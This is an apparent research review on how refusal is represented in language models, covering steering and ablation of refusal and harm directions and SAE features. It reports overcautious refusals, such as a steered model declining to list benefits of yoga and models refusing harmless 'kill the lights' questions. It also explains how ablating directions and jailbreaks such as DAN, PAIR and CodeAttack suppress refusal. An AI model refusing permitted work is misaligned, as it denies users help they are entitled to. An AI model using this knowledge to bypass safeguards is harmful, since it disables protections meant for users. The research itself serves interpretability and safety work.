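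The clearest measurements of refusal come from *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. Sun and colleagues derived one direction for valence and one for arousal from text labelled with emotions, then added them at every layer and token of Llama 3.1 8B. The model refused less often as arousal increased. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it refused 93.5% of the time at an arousal steering strength of −0.30, 86.5% without steering and 59.5% at +0.30. Nine random directions had almost no effect.

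The same steering also caused over-refusal. At a strength of −0.45, refusals on XSTest rose from 8% to 86%, but this figure is less reliable because between 29% and 71% of the arousal-steered outputs at that strength were no longer normal text. Below a strength of 0.20, nearly all of the text was normal, but the effects were smaller. Steering by 0.10 in either direction changed refusals on HarmBench by about four percentage points. Lowering valence also raised refusals on XSTest, from 8% to 55% at −0.30, but its effect was less consistent on other tests.

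Sun and colleagues note that words that typically begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", are less pleasant and lower in arousal (emotional intensity) than words that begin an answer, such as "Here". They think steering towards low arousal makes the refusal words more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from them. When they froze the scores of 21 refusal words after the first token, refusals on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. But with the refusal words frozen, steering at −0.10 still raised refusals from 26.0% to 44.0%. Either the frozen scores already carried the effect of the steering, or steering also acts in another way.

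If this explanation is right, steering could change refusal without any judgement that the request is offensive or harmful. The explanation also implies that offensive words would have two opposing effects on refusal. People rate these words as both unpleasant and intense, and in this model unpleasantness tends to raise refusal while intensity lowers it. However, a slur in a request may not act like steering applied to every token, and the paper did not test slurs.

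Emotional wording in the request itself can raise refusal slightly. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a first-person statement of emotion to the start of requests from existing safety tests, leaving the task unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4%, and its activations moved towards refusal. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift. Some of the extra "refusals" may be replies that comfort the user but never get to the task, and the paper uses such a reply as its opening example of the problem.

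They then tried to undo the effect by subtracting the average change that emotional wording had caused in refusal-related SAE features. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 18.8%, and the model still complied with none of the harmful ones. Reversing a random direction reduced refusals of harmless requests almost as much, to 19.5%, but the model then complied with 7.7% of the harmful requests. The main advantage of using the chosen features was therefore that it preserved refusals of harmful requests. The emotional statements expressed the user's feelings and were not insults or slurs, so repeating the experiment with matched offensive and neutral wording would test more directly whether offـensiveness causes refusal.

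## The direction that controls refusal

Directions for sentiment, emotion or toxic language affect refusal only as a side effect, if at all. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal itself. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network).

### Switching refusal on and off

The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Because they chose the direction for its control over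 refusal, it may not be the one that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

The researchers used new prompts for the final test. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction stopped most of these refusals. The replies also scored lower for safety, so the models were often complying and not just producing gibberish. In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models refused requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

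In an informal replication on Llama 3.1 8B, published as a forum post, adding the direction made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests. After ablation, only 3 of 100 replies to harmful requests counted as refusals, and all three were compliant replies that contained a word on the list used to detect refusals. Before any steering, the same list had wrongly flagged 15 replies to harmless requests, including one that asked the user for a missing news article.

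Arditi and colleagues also checked, in Qwen 1.8B, whether the direction is active without steering. Harmful instructions produced high activation along the direction, and adding random text to them made little difference. Adding a string designed to prevent refusal lowered the activation almost to the level of harmless instructions. The direction therefore tracks refusal without steering too, although this check covered only one string and one model.

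### Why the contrast is ambiguous

These experiments measure refusal and the safety of replies. They do not show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning "remains unclear". They named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, and suggest that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

The problem is that the two sets of instructions differ in topic and alarming words as well as in harm. The model also refuses nearly all of the first set and answers nearly all of the second. The activations come from the last tokens before the reply, where an upcoming refusal is likely to be visible.

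In an invented example, three perpendicular directions represent how harmful a request is, how alarming or offensive its wording is, and whether the model is about to refuse it. A typical harmless request has the values (0, 0, 0) and a typical harmful one has (2, 1, 2). The difference in means is therefore (2, 1, 2), which combines all three directions. A harmful request that the model is about to answer, (2, 0, 0), has the same projection onto this difference, about 1.33, as a harmless request that it is about to refuse, (0, 0, 2).

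Ablating the direction turns the typical harmful request into (0, 0, 0), and adding it turns the typical harmless request into (2, 1, 2). Whichever of the three values causes refusal, ablation would stop it and addition would start it, as Arditi and colleagues observed.

*Which Words a Model Fears* tested 130 harmful requests that all eight of its models sometimes answered. Adding one alarming but unrelated word to the end of a request raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The study also derived a direction from such words. Adding this direction to the activations, without the word, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, and subtracting it when the word was present removed 41% to 92% of the word's effect.

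Offensive words can have the same effect on harmless requests. The researchers took ten words that ranked near the top of their list, including sexual terms and a racial slur, and appended each to 20 requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refuses. The model then refused 26% to 58% of the time, depending on the word, compared with at most 9% for neutral words. This is direct evidence that such words cause refusal. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have classified the altered request as harmful.

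The direction for alarming words is probably only part of the refusal direction. Subtracting the alarming-word direction from Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the highest strength tested lowered refusals of harmless but alarming requests from 88.6% to about 67%, but lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98.6% to about 94.5%. The comparison with Arditi and colleagues' experiment is imperfect because this one changed two tokens at one layer, while theirs ablated the refusal direction at every token and layer.

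Harm seems to matter more to refusal than alarming words do. Kwon sorted requests into four groups of 120, according to whether they were harmful and whether they contained an alarming word. In a statistical model with both factors, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 and alarming wording by about 9. The refusal direction was also closer to the harm direction (cosine 0.34) than to the wording direction (0.13). Both cosines are low, so neither property explains most of the refusal direction. The groups also came from different collections, so differences in topic and style may have affected the results. The list of alarming words covered subjects such as weapons, drugs and sex rather than slurs.

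*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), which studies models that take spoken requests, interprets its direction with similar caution, as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness. Weakening a refusal also did not always produce a harmful answer, since ablating the direction turned between none and 75% of refusals into harmful answers, depending on the model.

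One way to separate harm from the upcoming refusal is to look for each at different tokens. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues take a harmfulness direction from the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens after it.

### Many directions can control refusal

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is not the only one that works. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Instead of averaging activations, they started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step to reduce

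loss = λ₁L(ablate) + λ₂L(add) + λ₃L(keep)

The first term is low when the model answers harmful requests after ablation. The second is low when the model refuses harmless requests after addition. The third is low when ablation leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged. The λ values set the weight of each term.

The third term reduces side effects. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference in means therefore seems to affect more than refusal, as expected from such a mixed contrast.

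Wollschläger and colleagues also found sets of perpendicular directions whose mixtures control refusal, as long as no direction has a negative weight. These mixtures form a cone. If b₁ and b₂ are two such directions, 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ also controls refusal, as do infinitely many other mixtures. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though control became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in small models.

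Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. When the researchers ablated one of two perpendicular directions, the activation along the other also fell in later layers, because those layers compute their output from the altered activations. They therefore searched for pairs in which ablating either direction barely affects the other at any layer. They found several directions that met this standard and still influenced refusal, although those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, so they probably affect partly different processes.

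This search shows which directions can control refusal, but the model may rarely use some of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing the prompt could suppress one of the independent directions, so at least that one responds to input. They also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they generated using the original difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

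Directions that control refusal need not be perpendicular either. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, used self-organising maps, which spread a grid of points over the data, and found several directions that were related but not identical.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they lack information or cannot do what the user asks. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They derived each direction from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

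In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Chance differences between small samples cannot explain this, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. Differences in topic may still account for some of the difference between kinds.

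Yet steering along these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The test set contained 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that without steering it refused half of each group. The table gives some of the results for Gemma. The last column comes from a separate set of 25 prompts per direction, for which a judge model sorted the replies by the reason they gave.

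| Requests used to find the direction | Refusals of requests it should refuse | Refusals of harmless requests | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Professional advice | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
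| Beyond the model's abilities | 98% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) |

These figures may make the directions look more alike than they are, because the steering was strong enough to make Gemma refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests still generally rose together. Some of the non-safety directions had more gradual effects. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at the reported strength, leaving refusals at 50% and 47%.

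The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing than in how often they refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand. Steered along the direction for professional advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer. The reasons matched the directions most clearly in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals instead.

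Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the wording of refusals more closely, using ten prompts that Gemma 2 9B already declines, such as requests to reveal its safety guidelines. Adding the difference between harmful and neutral prompts raised the rate of words and phrases about danger or harm from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size left it between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. So the kind of direction that can cause refusal can also change how the model explains a refusal it would have given anyway. This helps explain the yoga reply, where the talk of danger may have come from the steering rather than from any assessment of yoga.

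They also found that different features contribute to different kinds of refusal. Ablating 250 SAE features related to harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100%. Ablating 250 features related to questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. The percentages are rough because each group had no more than 20 prompts, but the contrast between them is large.

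Khindkar and Povarova interpret the refusal direction as a mixture of components for different kinds of request, but their geometric evidence is weak. They trained a classifier to separate harmful prompts from neutral ones, and its direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means. The classifier for questions about the model gave a cosine of 0.24. But the harmful-prompt classifier and the difference in means use the same contrast, and with ten prompts per group in 3,584 dimensions, two methods can easily give different directions for one property. The ablation results are better evidence of separate components.

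### How one control can affect many components

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why such different directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal in Gemma and Llama, they selected the features that were active much more often for requests the model refused than for those it answered. A small core of features recurred across many kinds of refusal, while others, such as features for legal disclaimers or for replies like "I don't understand", appeared in only one or a few. Weighted sums of the selected features closely matched the original directions, with average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97.

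A shared core could explain the results. Suppose, for example, that each refusal direction is the sum of a core c and one specialised part, such as a or b, and that all these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The directions c + a and c + b would then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the range found in Gemma. Adding either direction would add the whole core, so both would cause refusal, while the specialised parts would affect the wording.

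By contrast, ablating the direction c + a from a request's activation c + b leaves ½c − ½a + b. Half of the core remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Ablating the sum of the core and the average of all 11 specialised parts removes the core completely.

The ablation results broadly fit this explanation. In a test that pooled different kinds of request, ablating the hate-speech direction stopped between 0.4% and 19.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Ablating a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped between 69.5% and 87.1%. The hate-speech direction can therefore cause refusal in general, but most refusals do not depend on it. Because requests for hate speech are both offensive and harmful, the direction does not represent offensiveness alone.

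The difference between two tests of the general safety direction is harder to explain. In one test, ablating it stopped most safety refusals, as Arditi and colleagues also found, and left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% for the non-safety kinds. In the pooled test, ablating it stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and at most 14.1% in the other two models. The mixed direction's advantage is large enough to be convincing, but the exact percentages seem to depend heavily on the test.

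The shared core does not show what models respond to when they refuse. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the features, and some of the shared ones received labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another. These features may represent something common to many refusals, such as the decision to decline, or the labels may be unreliable. The researchers also measured features just before the reply, where the decision is likely to be represented more strongly than the wording that led to it.

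### Redundancy

Refusal also appears to be stored redundantly across layers, but the only evidence is a forum post reporting the replication on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The author computed a separate refusal direction for each of the 32 layers. After ablating each layer's own direction in every layer, 3 of 100 replies were still marked as refusals. Ablating all of them except layer 12's, which had the strongest effect on its own, left 2. The author concludes that no single layer is necessary.

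The test does not show that each layer holds an independent copy of the signal, because layers pass information forward through the residual stream and one signal can be readable in many of them. When the ablation skips layer 12, the ablation at layer 13 can still remove whatever passed through. A stronger test would be to ablate the direction only in early layers and check whether later layers rebuild it.

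There is better evidence for backup components. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of SAE features whose removal makes the model comply instead of refusing. According to Joad and colleagues, it found features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. Measuring the unmodified model would miss these features, even though they can keep the model refusing after an ablation.

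Developers can also train such redundancy into a model, which affects how much anyone can rely on a single direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3 8B so that it could still refuse after losing a refusal direction. When they added the learned directions one at a time, five lowered the model's compliance rate below 80%, three of those below 10%.

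If researchers ablate an offence direction, backup components could hide a real effect of offence on refusal. Measuring the refusal features before and after the ablation would help reveal these backups, because they should become more active only after the ablation.

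## Whether a judgement of harm or offence causes refusal

Several experiments show that changing a model's representation of harm changes how readily it refuses. No published experiment appears to have done the same for offensiveness while keeping harm constant, so it is still a hypothesis that offensive wording produces a representation of offence and that this representation causes refusal.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

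Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused the same harmful instructions much less often without the template tokens that normally follow them. This suggested that refusal forms at the template tokens, after the model has processed the request.

They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last template token, in versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. At each position they located two clusters, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it answered. Since refusal matches harmfulness in both clusters, the clusters alone cannot show which of the two the activations represent. The model's mistakes, where it refused a harmless instruction or answered a harmful one, can help distinguish them.

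At the last instruction token, the activations for instructions that the model mishandled lay closer to the cluster that matched the instructions' harmfulness, so a harmless instruction that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless instructions. At the last template token, the activations lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour, so the same instruction resembled the harmful ones that the model refused. If a model refused the student's question about the slur in this way, its activations would resemble those for harmless instructions at the end of the question and those for refused instructions a few tokens later.

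Zhao and colleagues point out that the pattern at the template tokens might also occur because the model has misjudged the harm by that point and refuses for that reason.

The reading at the last instruction token has a different weakness, which is that it can depend on how the instruction ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) derived a harm direction at that token in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained the projections onto the direction. Harmful and harmless instructions from different collections can end differently, for example with or without a full stop, and a difference in means will include that difference. Projections from models trained with the same recipe still correlated at 0.74 after the researchers removed the differences between endings, so the projections also contained other information.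 Zhao and colleagues studied other models, but their clusters could have the same problem.

### A question that reverses the answers

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. It is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions do different things.

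Zhao and colleagues solved this by asking the model about the request. They wrote, for example, that a user wants to make a cake, and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this test, a judgement of harm leads to a word of agreement, while a push towards refusal leads to "No". The slides for the paper illustrate the main results with two requests:

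| Request | Steering | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The refusal direction's effect on the bomb request is the most informative result. Steering along this direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have kept it at "Certainly". The cake result is less informative because the steering may have been too weak to have an effect.

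A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post objected that "No" is an answer in this test, not a refusal. One of the researchers confirmed that the test's "refusal rate" is the share of "No" answers, and suggested that the direction may work by making refusal words more likely. This is consistent with the emotion-steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, in which much of the effect was traced to words such as "can't" and "sorry". The researcher expected that without the two fixed options, a steered model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No".

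The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects a model's judgement of a request and can cause refusal. It does not establish that the model uses this direction in its ordinary refusals.

A strong internal signal that a request is harmful often fails to make a model refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal high. They used the harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harm signal also changed little when they trained models to accept harmful instructions.

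### From specific harms to refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps that lead to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million sparse features replace the neurons of the MLP layers. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly features raise or lower each other's activation and the scores of possible next words in the reply. They then tested the graphs by changing features in the original model.

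One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refuses to advertise the combination but will advertise either product alone. Nothing in the prompt is offensive, so the refusal has to depend on the danger of combining them.

In the graph for a direct question about making a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for weapons. Those features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These then activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which make "I" the likely first word of the reply.

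Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement across 200 varied harmful prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as hidden access to a computer system, were active mostly in ordinary text. These fed into features for harmful requests in general, which were active mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. Feature sets learned only from pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general representation of harmful requests, which triggers refusal.

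Researchers used a partly successful jailbreak to compare the effects of an alarming word and a harmful request. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote "BOMB" and listed some ingredients before it refused to continue. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at the word "BOMB", the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts had much less effect, raising the probability of refusal to at most 6% at every strength tested.

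In this case, recognising what the user wanted mattered far more than the alarming word "bomb". But the comparison covers a single prompt, the first feature was at ten times its later natural level, and "bomb" is not an offensive word. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

Haiku can refuse for reasons other than harm. When a user asks which sport an unknown person plays, the model apologises instead of guessing. "Can't answer" features appear to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. An offensive word could in principle also cause refusal through a separate mechanism.

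### Do refusal directions represent harm?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly encodes a shallow signal to refuse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest instead that the directions in earlier work, such as the one Arditi and colleagues found, may represent harm in general. They caution that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in those studies, so that stopping its refusals requires changing an earlier step.

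The two groups may be describing different parts of the same process. Lindsey and colleagues observed that harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the start of the reply. These line breaks are template tokens, which is where Zhao and colleagues find the representation of refusal. A difference in means computed on these tokens could include both a general representation of harm and the signal to refuse.

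The overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The directions are closest around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in late layers such as layer 27. In the same model, Yeo and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction at layer 11. A direction that controls refusal well may therefore come from the layers where harm and refusal are hardest to separate. In that case, Lindsey and colleagues could be right about the directions most researchers use, even though the model separates harm from refusal in other layers.

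Repeating the cake and bomb test at every layer would help settle the disagreement. At layers where the refusal direction mainly represents harm, adding it should change the cake answer to "Certainly" and leave the bomb answer unchanged. At layers where it mainly represents refusal, both answers should be "No". Researchers with access to Claude could run the same test on its harmful-request features. If those features caused refusals but did not change the answer about harm, their label would be misleading.

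Lindsey and colleagues also ask whether many kinds of harm lead to a single yes-or-no decision about refusal, or whether the model keeps separate signals for different reasons to refuse, such as a request being politically charged. If the signals are separate, offence could more easily cause refusal without any judgement of harm.

### Features that lead to refusal in smaller models

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They measured the projection onto that direction at layer 15 and computed its gradient g at layer 5. The gradient shows which small changes to the early activations would raise the later projection most. For an SAE feature with direction v, the score at each token is

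score = g · v

The researchers summed each feature's scores over the prompt, then added the features with high totals to the prompt's activations to see whether the model refused.

The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that seemed close to the border of refusal. One was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers with friendly advice. The feature with the highest score for raising refusal responds to erotic and pornographic text, followed by features for sexual violence and domination. The features that would lower refusal most included social gestures, farewells and greetings. When the researchers added the "sexual content" feature, the model refused, objecting to generating sexually explicit material.

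The other prompts gave similar results. With an "infectious disease" feature added, the model refused to explain a laboratory experiment and mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen". With a "scam" feature added, it treated a question about getting paid by a client as a request for help with fraud.

The "sexual content" feature is the closest of these to offensiveness, although sexual words are often more taboo than offensive. It may cause refusal because it makes the hug look unwanted, or because the model learned to decline sexual material as a category. Measuring activation along the harmfulness direction while adding the feature would help distinguish these explanations.

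The method finds features that could cause refusal, whether or not they were active in the original prompt. The model had answered all three prompts, so none of these features had caused a refusal without steering. The researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and the three handmade prompts may not be typical. A commenter on the post also noted that the wording of the refusals is only circumstantial evidence of their cause.

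Yeo and colleagues tested the step from harm to refusal more directly. For seven kinds of harmful request, they found the SAE features with the most influence on refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They classed features common to all seven kinds as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the more specific ones as harm features. They then set the harm features to −3 times their usual activation and measured

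suppression = (refusal activation before − refusal activation after) / refusal activation before

| Model | Features changed | Suppression of refusal features | Fall in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

The word "I" serves as a sign of refusal because these models usually begin refusals with it. The random sets contained 100 times as many features as the harm sets, so general disruption cannot easily explain the difference. The result is some of the best evidence that harm representations contribute to refusal, because lowering them weakened the refusal features and changed the likely reply.

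The study by Yeo and colleagues does not settle the disagreement between Zhao and Lindsey, because they sorted features by how many of the seven kinds of harmful request shared them, not by what the features represent. A feature for harmful requests in general would be common to all seven kinds, so they would have counted it as a refusal feature. They also searched only the ten features per layer that were most similar to the refusal direction, so they would have missed a representation of offence that affected refusal but whose direction was very different.

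The same features help explain jailbreaks. The researchers compared harmful requests that succeeded because they were disguised as harmless with plain versions that the models refused. In Llama, the disguise lowered the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account. In Gemma, it lowered the refusal features by 73% and the harm features by 49%, so the disguise also hid much of the harm.

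### One representation of harm or many

If hateful requests had their own direction, separate from those for weapons or fraud, it would be a natural place to look for a representation of offensiveness. The evidence for such a direction is mixed. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The forum post *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, which studies an open model, also finds that the subcategories share some structure but do not converge on a single direction.

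By contrast, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found almost a single direction in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 55 linear probes, each for one kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise a set of vectors, on the probes' weights. If σ₁ is the strength of the main direction, then in every layer but one

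σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The design may have exaggerated this similarity. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and ten harmless prompts from one general collection. Any difference in style between that collection and the harmful prompts could appear in all 55 probes. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on similar prompts but 65% on prompts from other collections.

The racial-hate probe is not a usable measure of offence. At one layer, the words that activated it most included "quantify", "wants", "within" and "better". *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* warns that a direction can separate familiar test prompts by superficial cues and fail on new ones.

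Shah and colleagues also ablated the main direction in five layers. Afterward, 91% of the model's replies to harmful requests were safe, compared with 89% before. If the model's refusals had depended on this direction alone, many more replies should have become unsafe. The model evidently had other information it could use, since new probes still reached about 87% accuracy after the researchers removed the original probes' directions.

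Steering along the main direction had a larger effect. It cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 94% to 50% in Llama, though the rate stayed at 100% in a Qwen2 model. Both the ablation and steering results measure how safe the replies were, not whether the model refused.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If a harm signal can be high while the refusal signal is low, strengthening the link between them might make a model safer. Chua and colleagues first examined how three jailbreaks affect the two signals in Llama 3.1 8B. DAN, which tells the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. PAIR, which rewords a request repeatedly, lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. This suggests that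 activity along the refusal direction doesn't always lead to refusal.

Their training method, HARC, penalises the model when either signal is too low on a harmful request:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here each p is the cosine between the model's activation and a direction, and m is the minimum value the researchers want. If m were 0.3, p_harm 0.4 and p_refusal 0.1, the loss would be 0 + 0.2, and training would raise only the refusal signal. On harmless requests, the method penalises positive values of either signal. It applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model may represent harm only once it starts writing the harmful answer.

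The table compares HARC with ordinary training on refusals of the same harmful prompts. Attack success is the average over four jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Refused on XSTest | Refused on CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
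| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Ordinary training made the models refuse harmful requests more often, but it also made them refuse many more harmless ones. HARC stopped more attacks while keeping over-refusal close to or below its original level.

These results fit the idea that refusal should follow harm, but they are weak evidence that a judgement of harm caused the refusals. HARC also trains the model on explicit refusal text, and its penalties raise the harm and refusal signals separately. Another training term, which ordinary training lacked, keeps replies to harmless requests close to the original model's and could explain much of the low over-refusal.

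HARC stopped CodeAttack least often, reducing its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts barely activate the harm direction, so the training has little to strengthen.

### Removing over-refusal without removing refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, came closest to isolating refusals caused by wording. They studied harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, Llama 2 7B declined to answer a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room because it associated the question with violence.

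They computed two differences in means, using 128 requests of each kind. Subtracting ordinary harmless requests from harmful ones gave a true-refusal direction t. Subtracting ordinary harmless requests from dangerous-sounding but harmless ones gave a false-refusal direction f. The directions overlapped, so ablating f also made the model answer many harmful requests. The researchers therefore removed the overlap:

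f′ = f − λ(t̂ · f)t̂

With λ = 1, f′ is perpendicular to t. For example, if t̂ is (1, 0) and f is (3, 2), f′ is (0, 2). A smaller λ leaves some of the overlap, so λ = 0.6 gives (1.2, 2).

The table shows how often Llama 2 7B answered requests after each ablation. The XSTest column covers 66 harmless requests that this model was especially likely to refuse.

| Direction ablated | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest selection |
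|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal without the overlap | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Ablating f′ made the model answer many more harmless requests, but it still refused nearly all harmful ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the last XSTest figure is 42.4% in the paper's main results. The gains were smaller in most other models. In Llama 3 8B, the ablation raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard requests answered from 27.3% to 47.6%, and the share of harmful requests answered from 3.1% to 6.1%.

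Some over-refusals therefore depend on a direction that has little effect on genuine refusals. We would expect this if alarming wording and harm contributed to refusal separately. But f′ could represent any remaining difference between the two harmless collections, including topic and style. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective false-refusal directions moved to around layer 24 as the researchers removed more of the overlap, compared with layer 13 for true refusal. A direction that late may affect the choice of reply without representing the wording of the request.

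Other over-refusals do depend on the overlap. With λ = 1, Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With λ = 0.8, it answered but warned that decapitation could harm the fish's health, and with λ = 0.6, it gave clear steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusal at λ = 1 to the violence that the fish question shares with harmful requests.

The same could happen with slurs. If the harmful requests include hate speech, the true-refusal direction may partly represent offensive language. Removing the overlap would then take that part out of f′, and the model might still refuse the student's question. Wang and colleagues' examples concern violence, so they don't test this.

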